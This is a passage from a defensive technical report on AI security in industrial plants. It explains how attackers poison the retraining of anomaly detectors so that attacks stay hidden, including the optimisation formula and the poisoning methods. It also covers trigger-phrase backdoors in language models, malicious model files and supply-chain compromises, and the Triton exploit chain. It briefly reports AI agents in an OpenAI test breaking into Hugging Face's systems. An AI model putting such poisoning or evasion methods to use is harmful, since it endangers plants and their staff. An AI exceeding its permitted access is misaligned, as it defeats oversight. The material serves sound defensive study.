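| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Departure from the main patterns in which signals vary together | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
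| Histogram-based detector | How common each signal's value is | 0.77 | 34% | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detector | The distance to the main clusters of normal data | 0.75 | 39% | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate the record from others | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | The distance from the centre of normal data | 0.73 | 32% | 0.60 |

Random injection did the most damage, and injecting 1% was enough to seriously degrade several detectors. The F1 score fell from 0.876 to 0.398 for the local outlier factor, from 0.848 to 0.335 for k-nearest neighbours, from 0.874 to 0.305 for the angle-based detector and from 0.881 to 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder. PCA's score fell by at most 0.045 in any condition. Because 12% of the records are attacks, a detector that flagged every record would score about 0.22. The three detectors that compare neighbours scored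 no higher than that in their worst conditions.

Similarity-targeted injection was often less harmful in small amounts, but the same three detectors failed as the amount approached 10%. Feature noise made little difference, but it was small and random, and Ozbek and colleagues caution that the result doesn't cover a steady bias or coordinated changes to several sensors.

### Why detectors that compare neighbours fail

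The problem is easiest to see in the k-nearest neighbours detector, which measures how far a new record is from the fifth-nearest record in its training data. If the training data contain five records of a similar attack, a new attack record has five close neighbours and looks normal. The researchers trained this detector on a sample of 50,000 records to save time, so 1% contamination added about 500 attack records, an average of 14 for each of the 36 attacks in SWaT.

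PCA is steadier because it learns patterns from all the training records, so a few attack records barely change them. An isolation forest combines 100 decision trees, each built from only 256 records. At 1% contamination, each tree's sample includes two or three attack records on average.

But the steadier detectors miss more attacks when the training data is clean. PCA missed 31% of attack records and the isolation forest 42%, compared with 14% for the local outlier factor. An operator who chooses PCA therefore accepts weaker detection every day in return for protection against a corrupted archive. This may be worthwhile where many people and programs handle the data, but probably not where engineers can check the archive thoroughly. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for k-nearest neighbours, so engineers can quickly rebuild it if they find bad records.

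The experiment probably overstates the effect of a typical archive error. Random injection took records from all the attacks, whereas one mislabelled period would usually contain a single attack. The random split also put records from the same attack, sometimes only seconds apart, in both the training and test data. For the LSTM autoencoder, some of the injected records could appear in the test period. The results therefore mainly show what happens when the archive already contains examples of the attack that comes later. A model trained on that archive might still detect a different kind of attack.

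The test made detection easier by using a clean validation set with labelled attacks. Few plants have one, and the same mistake could corrupt the validation data too.

### False readings that retraining absorbs

A detector trained only once becomes less accurate because of drift. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two recordings from the same testbed, in which drift had made a detector trained on the older data useless. Many operators would therefore want to retrain regularly on recent data. A natural precaution is to use only data that raised no alarm.

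The 2021 study by Kravchik and colleagues showed how an attacker can get around this precaution by moving the readings gradually towards the planned attack. The attacker controls one sensor, and the PLC and the detector both receive its false values. This restricts the attacker more than most research on concealment attacks does, where the attacker can send different values to each. But the study assumes that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights and when it retrains.

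In a simplified example, a detector expects a tank level of 600 mm and raises an alarm if the reading differs by more than 50 mm. An attacker wants to report 700 mm. Each retraining moves the expected level halfway towards the latest false reading.

| Step | Reported level | Expected level | Residual | Expected level after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First false reading | 640 mm | 600 mm | 40 mm | 620 mm |
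| Second false reading | 660 mm | 620 mm | 40 mm | 640 mm |
| Third false reading | 680 mm | 640 mm | 40 mm | 660 mm |
| Planned attack | 700 mm | 660 mm | 40 mm | |

No step raises an alarm. At the start, a reading of 700 mm would have had a residual of 100 mm. However, a true reading of 600 mm now has a residual of 60 mm and does raise an alarm. This is another problem for the attacker, because staff would soon notice a detector that raised alarms during normal operation.

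The attacker therefore has to make the detector accept the planned attack while keeping both the poison and normal data below the alarm threshold. Kravchik and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem, which in slightly simplified notation is

minimise L(A, w(P)) over P, subject to g(P, w(P)) ≤ τ and g(V, w(P)) ≤ τ

P is the poison, A is the planned attack and V is a set of normal data. w(P) is the detector's weights after retraining on the old data and the poison. L is the retrained detector's error in rebuilding the attack, g is the smallest residual in the detection window and τ is the alarm threshold. Unlike the simplified detector, an autoencoder has no single expected level, so it can learn to rebuild levels of both 600 and 700 mm.

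The researchers used two methods to construct the poisoned data. Interpolation starts from normal readings and moves part of the way to the attack, taking a smaller step whenever the detector raises an alarm. The back-gradient method works backwards through training to calculate how a change in the poisoned data would alter the final weights. Both methods add clean data if the detector starts raising alarms on normal operation.

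### Results on seven attacks

Kravchik and colleagues tried to hide seven SWaT attacks, each of which falsified a tank level so that the PLC would overfill or drain a tank. The next table shows how many poison samples interpolation needed. Each sample is a series of readings long enough to follow the signal's normal cycle. The sequence length is the number of consecutive readings the autoencoder rebuilds at once.

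| False level | Alarm threshold | Length 2 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 tank, rising 1 mm a second | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Stage 3 tank, raised above the danger mark | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Stage 3 tank, falling 1 mm a second | 0.1 | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Stage 4 tank, set below the low mark | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| Stage 3 tank, set above the danger mark | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
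| Stage 1 tank, set above the high mark | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Stage 1 tank, set below the danger mark | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

Interpolation hid all seven attacks from the detector that used the shortest sequences and six from the other detectors. The back-gradient method hid fewer, six at sequence length 2 and four at length 30, so hiding the attacks did not require a sophisticated algorithm.

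Longer sequences make poisoning harder because the detector's sequences overlap. Each false reading appears in many of them and has to look right in every one. Increasing the sequence length from 1 to 30 only slightly lowered the detector's average F1 score over all the SWaT attacks, from 0.846 to 0.828.

The alarm threshold also matters a great deal. The researchers scaled each signal so that its normal range had a width of 1, so a threshold of 0.2 allows an error of a fifth of that range. At 0.2, the two attacks that changed the level by 1 mm a second needed only one or two poison samples at any sequence length. At 0.1, the slowly falling level became impossible to hide with sequences of ten readings or more. The researchers could lower the threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms on SWaT, but such a tight limit might not be practical in a working plant with more varied conditions.

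They also combined two detectors, one using sequences of 2 readings and the other using sequences of 22, and raised an alarm if either detected an anomaly. On artificial signals, hiding a change of half the normal range took 8 poison samples against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone and 62 against both together. The result is promising, but they did not repeat the test on plant data.

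### Why an earlier study found resilience

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They tried to hide ten SWaT attacks from a similar autoencoder and failed every time. When they made the false values smaller, they could hide four of the attacks, though one of these was now too small to raise an alarm even without poisoning. Adding two related signals to the model blocked three of the four, and halving the threshold blocked the fourth.

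The number of signals doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ. For two attacks on the first tank, both studies used the same four signals, a threshold of 0.2 and sequences of two readings. With these settings, the 2020 attempt failed even for a much smaller false value, while interpolation in the 2021 study succeeded with only one or two samples.

The most likely explanation is how the researchers constructed the attacks. In 2020, they used values recorded during the real attacks on the testbed, most of which were far outside the range in the training data. One false level reached 1.81 on a scale where the highest training value was 1. For the 2021 study, the researchers did not know the true levels behind the recorded false ones, so they altered stretches of normal training data instead. They changed the level by no more than the width of its normal range. Unlike the real recordings,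 the altered data also leaves out much of the plant's reaction to the false level.

The 2021 tests on artificial signals support this explanation. The attacker could hide a change of up to 0.9 when the false signal stayed within its normal range, but only up to 0.5 when it went outside that range, which was also the limit set by the network's design. Gradual poisoning is therefore mainly a threat when the sensor could plausibly report the false value. An ordinary range check would catch many of the more extreme values.

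### A plant that reacts to the poison

Recorded data cannot show how a plant responds to poisoned readings. The false readings also reach the PLC, which moves valves and pumps in response. This changes other measurements and may alert the detector. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, using the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 adjustable variables. Their attacker falsified one sensor to force a shutdown elsewhere in the plant.

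In one attack, a sensor gave falsely high readings of the flow of liquid out of a vessel called the separator. The controller partly closed a valve to compensate, and liquid built up in the separator. When the false readings stopped nearly three hours later, the controller received the true, low reading and opened the valve. Liquid surged into the next vessel and rose above its safety limit, and the plant shut down.

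The researchers poisoned the detector in all four attacks they designed. Without poisoning, it raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack. After 4 to 11 poison samples, it raised none in three of the attacks. In the fourth, it raised 71 alerts just before the shutdown, too late to be of much use.

Poisoning data on the simulator took far more work than poisoning recorded data. The same attack could succeed or fail depending on when it began, and the poison could shut the plant down too early. The researchers had to train one model to predict how the plant would react and another, using between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases per attack, to predict whether it would shut down. An attacker without an accurate simulator would find this very difficult, and experimenting on the real plant would risk discovery. The researchers tested only interpolation on the simulator because the back-gradient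 method behaved too erratically to produce suitable training data for the two prediction models, and the plant's response made the method's calculations noisier and slower.

The researchers also used artificial signals to test whether the attacker needs an exact copy of the detector. Their table lists 16 settings in which back-gradient poison worked against the original detector. It still worked in 13 of them when the defender used a different training algorithm, and in 9 with another. The text of the paper gives much lower success rates, 40% and 28%, because it counts 32 original successes instead of 16. Against a different type of neural network, the poison failed in all 70 settings, but it reduced the residual by a similar amount. An attacker with an imperfect copy could still weaken the detector, and stronger poisoning might be enough to hide the attack.

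### Fractions and fixed counts

Researchers often measure poison as a percentage of the training data, as Ozbek and colleagues do. This suggests that a larger archive is harder to poison, which is true for some industrial detectors. Kravchik and Shabtai found that the number of poison samples they needed grew almost in proportion to the amount of training data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a small number of poisoned documents could train a large language model to write gibberish whenever it encountered a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained the phrase followed by gibberish. The attack worked with 250 documents on every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but failed with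 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. A company that fine-tunes a language model on its maintenance records therefore can't assume that having many genuine records will protect it.

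The difference probably comes from what the clean data contain. Ordinary text almost never includes the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to undo the poisoning. A poisoned plant detector has to accept a combination of readings that conflicts with its normal data, so adding more normal data helps counter the poisoning. But a detector can also be vulnerable to a fixed number of poisoned records. If k-nearest neighbours uses all its training data, five poisoned records of an attack remain close to a new record of that attack however many normal records engineers add.

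Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish attack would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a finished assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Clean data may therefore help more when added after poisoning than when mixed with the poisoned data.

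### Protecting the archive

The main official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency published with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA encourages owners of critical infrastructure, among others, to review it (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025).

The agencies recommend recording the data's provenance (where it came from and what was done to it) in a digitally signed ledger that users can add to but not rewrite. If an engineer rescales a signal, for example, the result becomes a new entry and the original stays in place. Operators should also store a hash of each dataset, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the data. Before each training run, the software should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the operator should stop training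 and audit the whole database.

Hashing and signing historian records would reveal changes made after the operator signed them. The hash would still match if a reading was false when it arrived, or if someone had mistakenly labelled an attack period as normal. Before signing an archive, engineers therefore need to compare it with alarm logs, maintenance records and incident reports, and leave out periods they cannot explain.

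NSA and its partners also advise operators to remove suspicious records before every training run. This should work well against crude errors, but Kravchik and colleagues got past a similar filter, which allowed retraining only on data that had raised no alarm. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes a similar weakness in controllers that engineers design directly from plant data. The screening test is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a record is, given how the signals normally vary together. An attacker who knew the plant's true behaviour and controlled the sensor channel could change the data without changing this score, and the resulting controller made the plant unstable.

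The agencies consider slow changes more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That may be true of most incidents, but gradual poisoning looks exactly like drift, so a plant that used this rule to decide which data to investigate would miss the attack that Kravchik and colleagues describe.

The agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but only when there are few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference in those cases. The approach is better suited to detectors like the autoencoder in the 2020 study, though the extra data must still come from a source the attacker does not control. Another month of readings from a compromised sensor may only add more poison.

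### Controlling retraining

An operator could avoid gradual poisoning by never retraining the detector, but it would become less accurate as the plant changed. A less drastic option is to require every retrained detector to pass a test on a frozen reference set before it goes into service. This set contains records from a period when engineers had checked the sensors, and it is stored where the retraining program cannot change it. The Kravchik studies did not test this control or human approval, so the case for both is based on how the attack works.

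Each retrained detector should be compared with the original as well as with the previous version. In the tank example, each of the three retrainings moved the expected level by 20 mm. All three would pass a rule that allowed a change of up to 25 mm from the previous version, but comparing the last detector with the original would show a total shift of 60 mm.

Besides normal records, the reference set needs examples of faults and attacks that the detector must still catch. A successful attacker has made sure that the poisoned detector raises no alarms on normal data, so it would pass a test that used only normal records. Engineers can create some of these examples by altering normal records, much as Kravchik and colleagues did. In the benchmark by Ozbek and colleagues, such a set would have revealed the damage immediately, because the F1 score was 0.40 instead of 0.88. A targeted attack is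 harder to find, because the detector may fail only on the attack that the poison was designed to hide.

The reference set also goes out of date. For example, after the operator installs a larger pump, a correctly retrained detector may fail a test against the old set. Someone then has to decide whether to replace part of the set, and an attacker would benefit from a hasty decision.

Human approval is most useful at this point. NSA and its partners call for verification and validation whenever new data enter a model. In a plant, this could include asking for a physical reason for each large change. If the expected tank level has risen by 60 mm, the reviewer should look for a maintenance record that explains it and have someone measure the level by other means. A graph of recent readings will not help much, since gradual poisoning is designed to look like ordinary change. Reviewers who have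 to approve a new detector every day will probably stop looking closely, so it makes sense to retrain less often and have automatic tests reject obvious failures first.

Operators can also hold new data for several weeks before training on it. If staff discover an intrusion during that time, they can discard the affected readings before any model has learned from them. For datasets collected from the web, the agencies recommend any reasonable measure that forces an attacker to keep control of the data for longer, and the same reasoning applies to sensor data. Operators can also make the retraining schedule unpredictable, so that an attacker who does not know it has to inject the poison repeatedly. The drawback of holding data is that after a legitimate change to the plant, the detector will raise false alarms for several weeks longer.

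## Compromised models, software packages and updates

An operator that protects its sensors and archives can still install a compromised model or program from a supplier. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run an AI system. This includes data, model weights, software libraries, hardware, cloud services and update channels, and few operators make all of these themselves.

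### What a plant receives from outside

Suppose an engineer wants a camera to spot cracked bottles on a filling line. Training an image model from scratch takes a lot of data and computing time, so the engineer downloads pretrained weights from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and fine-tunes them on photographs of bottles. Opening the model file requires a software library such as PyTorch, which depends on other packages. The engineer may put the program and its libraries into a container, a bundle that runs the same way on different computers, and compress the weights to fit a small device beside the line.

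| What the plant receives | What a compromise could do |
|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Make the model fail in conditions the attacker has chosen |
| Model file | Run the attacker's code when a program opens the file |
| Software library | Run the attacker's code during installation or use |
| Container | Bring in any compromised library it contains |
| Vendor device with built-in AI | Any of the above, out of the operator's sight |
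| Update | Replace a sound component with a compromised one |

Vendor devices with built-in AI, such as cameras and motor drives, are the hardest to check because the operator often cannot inspect the model file or find out which libraries the device uses. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a grid operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant. The attacker compromises a model update or a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, which staff under time pressure might accept. An operator can test a device it cannot inspect by running the same inputs through it before and after each update, although this would miss a fault that appears only in conditions the test leaves out.

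### One supplier and many plants

Plants with separate networks and staff can still fail together if they install the same component, which Thapa and colleagues call common-mode exposure. If K-water, for example, sent the same compromised model file to all 43 plants in its AI programme, their separate locations would offer no protection. Buying from two suppliers helps less than it seems if both build on the same library. Evidence that AI failures spread between infrastructure systems is still thin, and only 23 of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed dealt with it.

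The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 showed that compromised packages can reach many users quickly. Developers use this Python package to connect their programs to language models from different companies. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, the attackers obtained a publishing token through a compromised dependency, the security scanner Trivy. They used it to publish versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords, keys and files during installation.

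The malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. Users first reported them after 79 minutes, and PyPI withdrew the files 72 minutes later. By then there had been more than 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute. Since LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installations automatically fetched the newest version. The number of affected computers was probably smaller, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly. Willison (2026) reported an early count by Daniel Hnyk of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Hnyk also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions.

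Attackers can use stolen tokens to compromise more packages, which then steal more tokens. Attackers also published malicious versions of a second package, telnyx, and those versions stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. The malware collected credentials and did not interfere with equipment, so the danger to a plant would depend on what those credentials gave access to.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face through its dataset-processing system and reached its source-control systems, according to a company timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models and says its containers and packages were checked and found clean. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this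 does not rule out that the intruders had enough access to make changes.

### Why opening a model file can run code

Opening a model file can be dangerous, even though a model is mostly a large set of numbers. Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a small program. Python follows its instructions to rebuild the saved object, and some of these instructions import a function and call it.

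A saved model might contain an instruction to call a function, which honest developers need for tasks such as reading the weights from another file and arranging them in a grid. An attacker can replace that function with one that runs a command on the computer. The command runs while the model is loading, before it makes any predictions. The model may then work normally, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the attack.

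Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025 that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files. In 21%, pickle was the only model format. Attackers use the format. Smith and Ingram cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024 and more in early 2025. These are a tiny share of the models on the site, but opening one is enough to compromise a computer.

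Other formats can have the same problem. The Keras library lets developers store small custom functions, called Lambda layers, in a model. A safe mode in newer versions blocks these layers, but Smith and Ingram note that Keras would still load the vulnerable code if a file came from an older version. Some repositories also include separate Python programs with their models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) counted 36,697 such repositories on Hugging Face, 1.74% of the total.

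### Two vulnerabilities from 2026

Even without pickle, a malicious model file can cause the software that loads it to run an attacker's code. Two vulnerabilities published in 2026 affected vLLM and SGLang, which are inference servers for language models, so plants are more likely to run them on business networks than near the equipment.

The vLLM vulnerability, CVE-2026-41523, arose because developers had written a safety check as an "assert" statement, which Python skips in optimised mode. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker could then publish a malicious model on Hugging Face and run code on any server that loaded it. Servers running Python in normal mode were not vulnerable, and vLLM version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw.

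SGLang's flaw was in how it handled a template stored in the model file. The template sets out how to arrange messages before the model processes them, and it can contain expressions for the server to evaluate. According to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, SGLang evaluated these expressions without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what code can do. A malicious template could therefore run code when a user asked the server to rank documents. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), the official vulnerability record, gives the same cause. CERT/CC received no response or patch from the maintainers while coordinating the disclosure, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests that the maintainers later fixed the flaw.

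The malicious SGLang file uses GGUF, a format designed for loading language models quickly. Kellas and colleagues knew of no dangerous operations in GGUF itself. The file's template was only text until the server evaluated it, so operators who avoid pickle still have to keep their server software up to date.

### Scanners, restricted loaders and safer formats

Scanners search a model file for functions on a list of dangerous ones, while restricted loaders allow only functions on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners with two restricted loaders, including their own PickleBall, on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, some real and some artificial.

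| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Restricted loader | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

Five of the models that ModelScan missed used functions not on its list, and three fetched the harmful part from elsewhere while loading. ModelTracer opens the model and monitors what it does, but it didn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious. An attacker can test a malicious file against a public scanner before uploading it, so scanners could miss a larger share of files from attackers who prepare carefully.

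Scanners can also leave whole file formats unchecked. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that Hugging Face's scanner did not flag 8,329 of 13,466 files (62%) in formats that can run code, mainly because it checked only pickle and related formats. Most of those files were probably harmless, so the 62% is not a miss rate for malware, and the scanner may have improved since then.

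The restricted loaders stopped every malicious model in the test, but they also blocked some that engineers would want to use. The weights-only loader rejected all 63 models from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models that would suit the bottle camera. PickleBall, which creates a separate approved list for each library by analysing the library's source code, loaded only 19 of the 63. People who cannot load a harmless model are likely to turn the protection off. Sometimes a library turns it off for them, as flair, a text-processing library, did when it disabled the weights-only loader in its own loading function so that its models would work.

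SafeTensors, an alternative format, stores only the weights, so the file contains no instructions for an attacker to replace. The operator still has to trust the program that uses the weights, which comes from elsewhere. Repositories that offer SafeTensors often also keep an old pickle copy, so engineers need to make sure their software loads the SafeTensors file. The format does not protect against harmful weights, so a poisoned anomaly detector would load safely but still miss the attack.

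### What hashes and signatures prove

An operator can use a hash to check whether a file has changed, but only if the correct hash came from a source the attacker does not control. An attacker who breaks into a download page can replace both the file and the hash next to it.

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every software package an application needs, and the installer rejects any file that does not match. A plant with a lock file made before the LiteLLM attack would have kept installing the earlier, clean version. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers, such as the output of the "pip freeze" command, is not a lock file because it contains no hashes.

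A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file and that it has not changed since.

In model signing, the publisher signs a list of hashes for all the files in a release, which can include templates as well as weights (Liu and Tsai, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, 2026). *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a signing framework, combines a transparency log with a statement about how someone signed a file. The log is a public record of signatures, so a publisher can search it for signatures that someone else made in its name.

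As with signed plant records, a valid signature does not show that the data used to train a model were true, or that the signer was honest. A supplier can sign a detector it unknowingly trained on attack records, and a thief with the supplier's private key could sign a malicious file.

The attackers who published the malicious LiteLLM versions had a genuine token, so the files on PyPI came from an authorised account. PyPI recommends replacing such long-lived tokens with Trusted Publishers, which issues a short-lived token for each release. It also produces a signed statement that lets users check whether a release came through the project's usual publishing process. An attacker who compromised that process could still produce a valid statement.

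Many developers do not sign their work. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits (recorded changes to source code) and found signatures on 17.59%. Only 0.02% of the signed commits used the family of signatures that includes Sigstore. These figures cover software in general, and signing for AI models is newer.

### Compressed copies of signed models

A signature on the original model does not cover a compressed copy. Many users run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Often someone other than the original developer makes this copy. That person can sign it, but the signature would be just as valid if the copy contained a hidden fault.

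An independent party could check a compressed copy by repeating the compression and comparing the hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to do this. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148, but no repository recorded the full software environment that produced the compressed file, and GGUF has no field for it. Small differences in how computers round numbers can change the result, so a mismatch would not prove tampering.

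The problem seems fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories. The published information was not enough, but after they worked out two missing details, seven of the eight matched exactly. After sustained work on Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of its packages.

An exact match still doesn't show whether the original weights were tampered with. Smith and Ingram cite research in which an attacker prepared a model so that compressing it triggered the harmful behaviour. Repeating the compression without any further tampering would produce the same harmful file. An engineer who puts a compressed model on the bottle camera should therefore run the acceptance tests on that version, since the original could pass them all.

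### Bills of materials

When someone discovers a flaw in a component, the operator needs to know which machines contain it. This can be difficult when the component comes inside another product. For the vLLM flaw, NVD also lists several Red Hat products as affected, including containers for Red Hat's AI Inference Server, and an operator could have bought one of these without choosing vLLM. Fixed versions of two of the containers were added to the record on 7 July 2026, 15 days after NVD received the report of the flaw.

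A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program and their versions. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) traces the idea back to manufacturers' parts lists. With an up-to-date SBOM for each device, staff could search for vLLM and find the affected machines in minutes. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds items such as the training datasets and the model the developer started from. If a dataset is found to contain poisoned records, the operator can find the models that used it.

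The information is often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models declared their training datasets, and 29.6% named a base model. A tool that builds an AIBOM from a repository's own description cannot fill these gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which audited 97,940 automatically generated AIBOMs, warns against assuming that one is complete because it exists. Thapa and colleagues also consider the tools immature. SBOMs are probably more useful to a plant today, because software packages have names and version numbers that a program can read directly, whereas the record of a model's history depends largely on what its developer chose to write down.

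A supplier can also leave something out of the list or describe it incorrectly. An operator could find some omissions by comparing an SBOM with the files in a container, but usually cannot check a claim about training data.

### Staged updates

Signatures and scanners cannot catch everything, so how quickly an update reaches every plant also matters. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore package versions published in, for example, the last three days. Both malicious releases in March 2026 were gone within four hours, so a three-day delay would have kept them out.

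A cooldown only helps if someone finds the problem before it ends. Malware that steals passwords is fairly easy for researchers to spot, but a model that fails only on one kind of attack could go unnoticed for years. A cooldown also delays security fixes. PyPI therefore advises combining it with a scan for known vulnerabilities, and notes that two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the cooldown for security updates by default.

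After the delay, a plant can introduce an update in stages. Engineers first open the file on an isolated computer with no passwords or plant connections, as Smith and Ingram recommend for pretrained models, and watch for unexpected network traffic. The new version can then run beside the old one on live data without controlling anything. If their results differ, someone has to explain why before the update goes to one plant, then the others. For the bottle camera, a few days might be enough to compare thousands of images. Rare faults may not occur in that time, so engineers should add stored pictures of cracked bottles.

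These steps take staff time and leave some plants on older software for longer. They also require the operator to control when updates arrive. A vendor device that downloads and installs its own updates bypasses all of them, unless the operator can turn off automatic updates or block the connection.

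## Attacks on the servers that run the model

An intruder who controls the inference server that runs a model can cause bad answers even if the model is sound and its supplier is honest. The intruder may also steal data or use the server to reach other computers. For the plant, the result is a wrong, outdated or late answer, or no answer at all.

### A request's path through the server

On a filling line, for example, a camera that looks for cracked bottles sends each photograph to the inference server as a request. The server checks who sent the request, if its owner has set up that check, and puts it in a queue. It then decodes the image, resizes it to suit the model, and selects the model, loading the weights into memory if they are not already there. Finally, it runs the model and returns "cracked" or "sound" to the PLC that moves the reject arm.

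| Step | What an intruder could read | What an intruder could change | What an intruder could stop or slow | What the plant would receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the request | Images, measurements, passwords | The input, or swap in an old one | The queue, by filling it | A wrong, stale or late answer, or none |
| Prepare the input | The decoded image | Its size, brightness or scaling | The decoder, with a malformed file | A wrong answer or none |
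| Load or select the model | The weights | Which model or version runs | Loading | A wrong answer or none |
| Compute | Values in memory | Values in memory | The calculation, by using up memory or processor time | A wrong or late answer, or none |
| Return the result | The predictions | The answer, or repeat an earlier one | Delivery | A wrong, stale or late answer, or none |

When a server stops responding, the effect depends on how the software that uses its output handles a missing answer. Suppose a server that forecasts the level of a water tank stops at 10:00, after forecasting 620 mm. If the operators' screen keeps the last value until a new one arrives, it will still show 620 mm at 10:30, when the water in a tank filling at 10 mm a minute will have risen by 300 mm. A blank space would be safer because staff would notice it.

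### A correct prediction after the deadline

Suppose the bottles are 100 mm apart and move at 500 mm a second, so five pass the camera every second. The reject arm is 400 mm beyond the camera. Each bottle takes 800 ms to get there, so the answer must arrive within that time. The PLC normally receives the answer early and waits for the bottle. If the answer is late, the PLC moves the arm at once.

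The server can process ten images a second, and the camera sends it five. An intruder who can also send it requests adds six more a second, so the queue grows by one image, or 100 ms of work, every second. The table shows the delay before the attack and seven seconds into it.

| Step | Before the attack | After seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Take and send the photograph | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| Wait in the queue | 0 ms | 700 ms |
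| Prepare the image | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Compute | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Return the answer | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Total | 300 ms | 1,000 ms |

By the time the model correctly finds a crack, the bottle is 500 mm from the camera and the next one is in front of the arm. The PLC removes that undamaged bottle, and the cracked one continues down the line. An engineer who checked only the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

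The plant could program the PLC to discard late answers and reject every bottle without an answer in time. Delays would then no longer let cracked bottles through, but the intruder could use them to make the line throw away good bottles. The same 700 ms delay would hardly matter to K-water's models, which make a prediction every one to five minutes.

### The 2025 chain of flaws in Triton

Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server, runs models built with any of the major AI frameworks, including the kind of image model a plant would use for inspection. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, which the security company Wiz published in August 2025, describes three flaws that together could let an attacker without a password take over the server.

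Triton passes each request to a backend, a component that runs models from a particular framework. The Python backend uses one process to handle requests and another to run the model. These exchange data through shared memory, an area that both can read and write. Each area has a name, and outsiders must not learn the name of the backend's private one. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker sends a very large request. It fails, and the error message includes the name of the private memory area.
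2. Triton lets users name a shared memory area of their own, to avoid sending large inputs and outputs over the network. It did not check whether the area belonged to the user. The attacker supplies the leaked name and can then read and write the backend's private memory through ordinary requests.
3. The attacker corrupts the backend's internal data or forges its internal messages, which can lead to full control of the server. Wiz withheld the details of this step.

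An attacker with full control of the server could steal the model, read the data or move on to other machines. Wiz also lists false responses among the possible results, so an attacker could make the server report every bottle as free of defects. Models that run on other backends may also be vulnerable, because several of those backends use the Python backend internally.

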